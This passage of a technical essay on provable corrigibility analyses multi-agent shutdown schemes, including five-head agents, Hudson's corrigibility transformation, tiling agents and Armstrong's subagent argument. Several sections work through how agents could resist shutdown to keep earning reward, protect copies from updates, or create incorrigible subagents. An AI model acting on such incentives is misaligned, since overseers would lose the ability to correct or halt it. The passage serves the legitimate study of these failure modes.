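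This comparison doesn't depend on how good the human's judgement is or on what other agents do. Within a single round, the five-head agent therefore avoids the non-compositionality that Agrawal and colleagues found, where agents that would each wait when alone no longer wait when they are together.

The weighted total is still one number per round, so it isn't obvious how this agent escapes the impossibility result. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* attributes the escape to the gaps between the weights. But the positive theorems also either cover only one round or cap the reward in every round, and such a cap rules out a tampering action that gives more than the normal maximum reward. These restrictions seem to explain the escape at least as much as the gaps do.

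### Does the theorem prove inheritance?

The version with many rounds lets the agent start new processes, using an action called "spawn". The paper's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to meet these conditions in all later rounds:

- It shuts down on request.
- It doesn't disable, hide or press the off switch, or increase the expected loss of human control.
- Every agent that it spawns meets the same conditions.

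The theorem assumes that a new agent inherits its creator's five heads, because it defines spawning that way. It limits the probability of failures by the original agent only. It offers some protection against unwanted copies, because spawning is an action like any other and the original should ask a human before doing it.

The error bound allows for heads that the agent has learned imperfectly and plans that fall short of the best. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned reward for a round and ε_ctrl the shortfall in planning, and let ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ). Over T rounds, the probability that the original agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

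ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

C is larger when safe behaviour wins a single round by smaller margins. Each margin must exceed the most the agent could gain across all later rounds by behaving unsafely now.

With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, this last requirement holds only if γ is below about 0.009. Other weights can allow a larger γ, but the paper's three margins together rule out any γ of 1/11 or more, whereas the paper gives a best-case limit of 1/3. At γ = 1/11, a reward in the next round counts for only about 9% as much as one now. The paper suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger, but that can't help once γ reaches 1/2, because clipping also limits what the agent gains by behaving safely.

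A small γ makes the error bound worse. When γ is below 1/11, each extra round multiplies the bound by more than 11. With γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the sum in brackets is about 540 billion, so the bound is informative only if ε × C is below about two in a trillion. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit overall is weaker still, because it requires the expected task score after every safe history to equal B, the highest possible score, and even then allows no error.

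A far-sighted agent of this kind could have a reason to resist shutdown in order to keep deferring, because the deference head rewards waiting and an agent that has shut down can't wait. Suppose a human will order a shutdown this round unless the agent, without asking, removes the reason for it. If the agent waits, it scores 1 on deference now and presumably 0 in every later round. If it acts, it scores −1 now and 1 in every later round. With γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, those later scores are worth 9, enough to outweigh the penalties if the task's weight is small.

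### Checking a modified agent

Even if every new agent inherits the right values, an attacker might change them later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that misbehaves if the program eventually halts and otherwise does nothing. A checker that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Engineers may still prove that a particular agent is safe, but no single method works for every agent.

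Checking becomes possible if the inspector considers only a fixed number of steps. The paper proposes a randomised test that runs in polynomial time and can keep the agent's code and data private. The paper's definition of safety requires zero probability of misbehaviour within those steps, but the test in the proof approves an agent if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below 1/4. It would therefore probably approve an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of all runs. A stricter test is easy to design. For example, 3,000 independent runs without misbehaviour give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

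Copying greatly increases the computation needed for simulation. If every agent can start one copy per step, there could be more than a billion agents after 30 steps. A quick check therefore needs a limit on the number of copies as well as on time.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson introduced in 2025, starts from almost any goal and changes how the agent earns its reward. With every action, the agent can also accept or reject any update to its goal, and rejecting is free. Shutdown counts as an update. The agent is then rewarded immediately according to

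reward = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if it accepts updates.

Q(s, a, reject) is the total predicted value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s and rejecting updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it rejects them, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. The agent gives no weight to later rewards because Q already includes the predicted future.

Suppose a job is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first reduces that by 1, and δ is 0.5. Doing the job and accepting updates is worth 10.5, while doing it and rejecting them is worth 10. Unplugging the switch first is worth at most 9.5, so the agent leaves the switch alone and accepts updates.

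Hudson's version of the off-switch environment sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs under two starting conditions, compared with 6% and 8% under standard training. The experiments didn't include agents that create other agents.

The extension to created agents uses the same idea. Suppose a helper is worth 20 to the agent if it keeps its goal, but only 12 on average if people can update it. An ordinary agent would give up as much as 8 to prevent updates. Hudson lets the agent reject updates to its helpers, to their helpers and so on, and again rewards it as if it had rejected them, so a helper that people can update is worth the full 20. An update takes effect only if the helper and all its predecessors accept it, and each earns the bonus for accepting.

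Making a helper correctable may still take extra resources, for instance in training. Hudson therefore keeps the large penalty for creating incorrigible agents, and acknowledges that the more useful those agents would be, the more complete the penalty's definition has to be.

The chain of approvals could be fragile. A predecessor that has already shut down can't approve anything, so the designers would need to choose a default answer for it. If 20 predecessors had to approve each update, and each independently blocked 1% of good updates, only 82% of those would go through.

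The chain also covers only an agent's own descendants. Suppose engineers start two copies, A and B, and A's goal counts B's output. If someone is about to update B in a way that would lower A's utility by 5, A will give up almost that much to prevent it, because the imagined refusal covers only A and the agents A has created. Neutral copies had the same reason to rescue each other. The designers could fix this by extending each copy's imagined refusal to all the others, but they would then again need to know which copies exist.

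### Trusting a successor's reasoning

All these methods assume that an agent can predict how its successor will behave. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified an obstacle to such predictions in their work on tiling agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine every action the successor will take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. To get this guarantee, the agent must prove in T that every statement T proves is true.

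By Löb's theorem, if the agent's theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So if T is consistent, the agent can't prove in general that its successor's reasoning is sound, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system if T included the assumption that the weaker system is sound. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so a chain of ten such systems would support only ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which successors to approve.

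The obstacle matters most for guarantees about everything a successor might decide to do. A routine that halts a program when a signal arrives can be much easier to verify, because it needn't depend on the program's other reasoning. Exact copies also avoid part of the problem, since Thornley's argument that a copy of a neutral agent is neutral requires only that the two are the same. The original agent doesn't have to be able to prove that the copy's reasoning is sound.

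### Caring about goals it may be given later

Armstrong argues that an agent can't reliably build corrigible subagents unless it gives at least slight weight to every goal that people might later give it. Suppose an agent makes paperclips, but its operators will almost certainly switch it to making staples. It can invest permanently in a paperclip company, or keep the option to sell its shares and buy into a staple company. It could also give the money to a subagent that will only ever pursue paperclips, or to one that its operators can redirect. Each subagent option has the same consequences as the matching investment, so a rule that covered only subagents would treat equivalent choices differently.

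Telling the agent to keep its future options open isn't enough, as Armstrong's example shows. If the agent stays flexible, it can later produce 100 units of value in either paperclips or staples. Another option allows 101 in paperclips but would destroy most of the world, with a value for staples between −1,000,000 and −999,000. This option leaves a wider range of outcomes open, but it is disastrous if the operators switch the goal to staples. To reject it reliably, the agent has to give staples some weight from the start.

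Utility indifference gives the value for staples zero weight, but a tiny weight is enough to reject the destructive option in this case. If the agent adds w times the value for staples to the value for paperclips, w only has to be slightly more than one in a million. If that option reduced the value for staples by only 100, w would have to be above 0.01. A very small weight therefore prevents catastrophes but permits a lot of lesser damage.

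Armstrong warns that the boundaries of the model are unclear. Taken literally, "every possible goal" includes pairs of exact opposites, which would cancel out if weighted equally, so designers would have to decide which goals the operators might plausibly choose. By the same argument, penalties like Hudson's may have limits, because an agent can sometimes get the effect of an incorrigible subagent without creating one, as with the permanent investment.

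### Which assumptions each approach removes

| | One agent | Perfect recall | Fixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | Removed if the copies share a goal, a plan and a shutdown signal | Kept, unless the copies agree on a plan in advance | Kept, since the plan must cover every possible copy |
| Holtman's correction | Kept | Kept | Removed for successors, but only by assumption for some subagents |
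| Five heads | Removed within a single round | Kept | Removed only by assuming inheritance |
| Corrigibility transformation | Kept | Kept | Removed if designers can list every way of creating an incorrigible agent |

Perfect recall is the hardest of the three to remove. Holtman includes a complete record of the past in every state, and the five-head agent chooses its actions using its full history. In partly observed environments, Hudson's main theorem treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state, which doesn't work for a forgetful agent. Such an agent might also forget which helpers it has started and so be unable to approve updates to them. A register outside the agent, listing every process and its creator, would solve that problem and also show operators where to send a shutdown signal.
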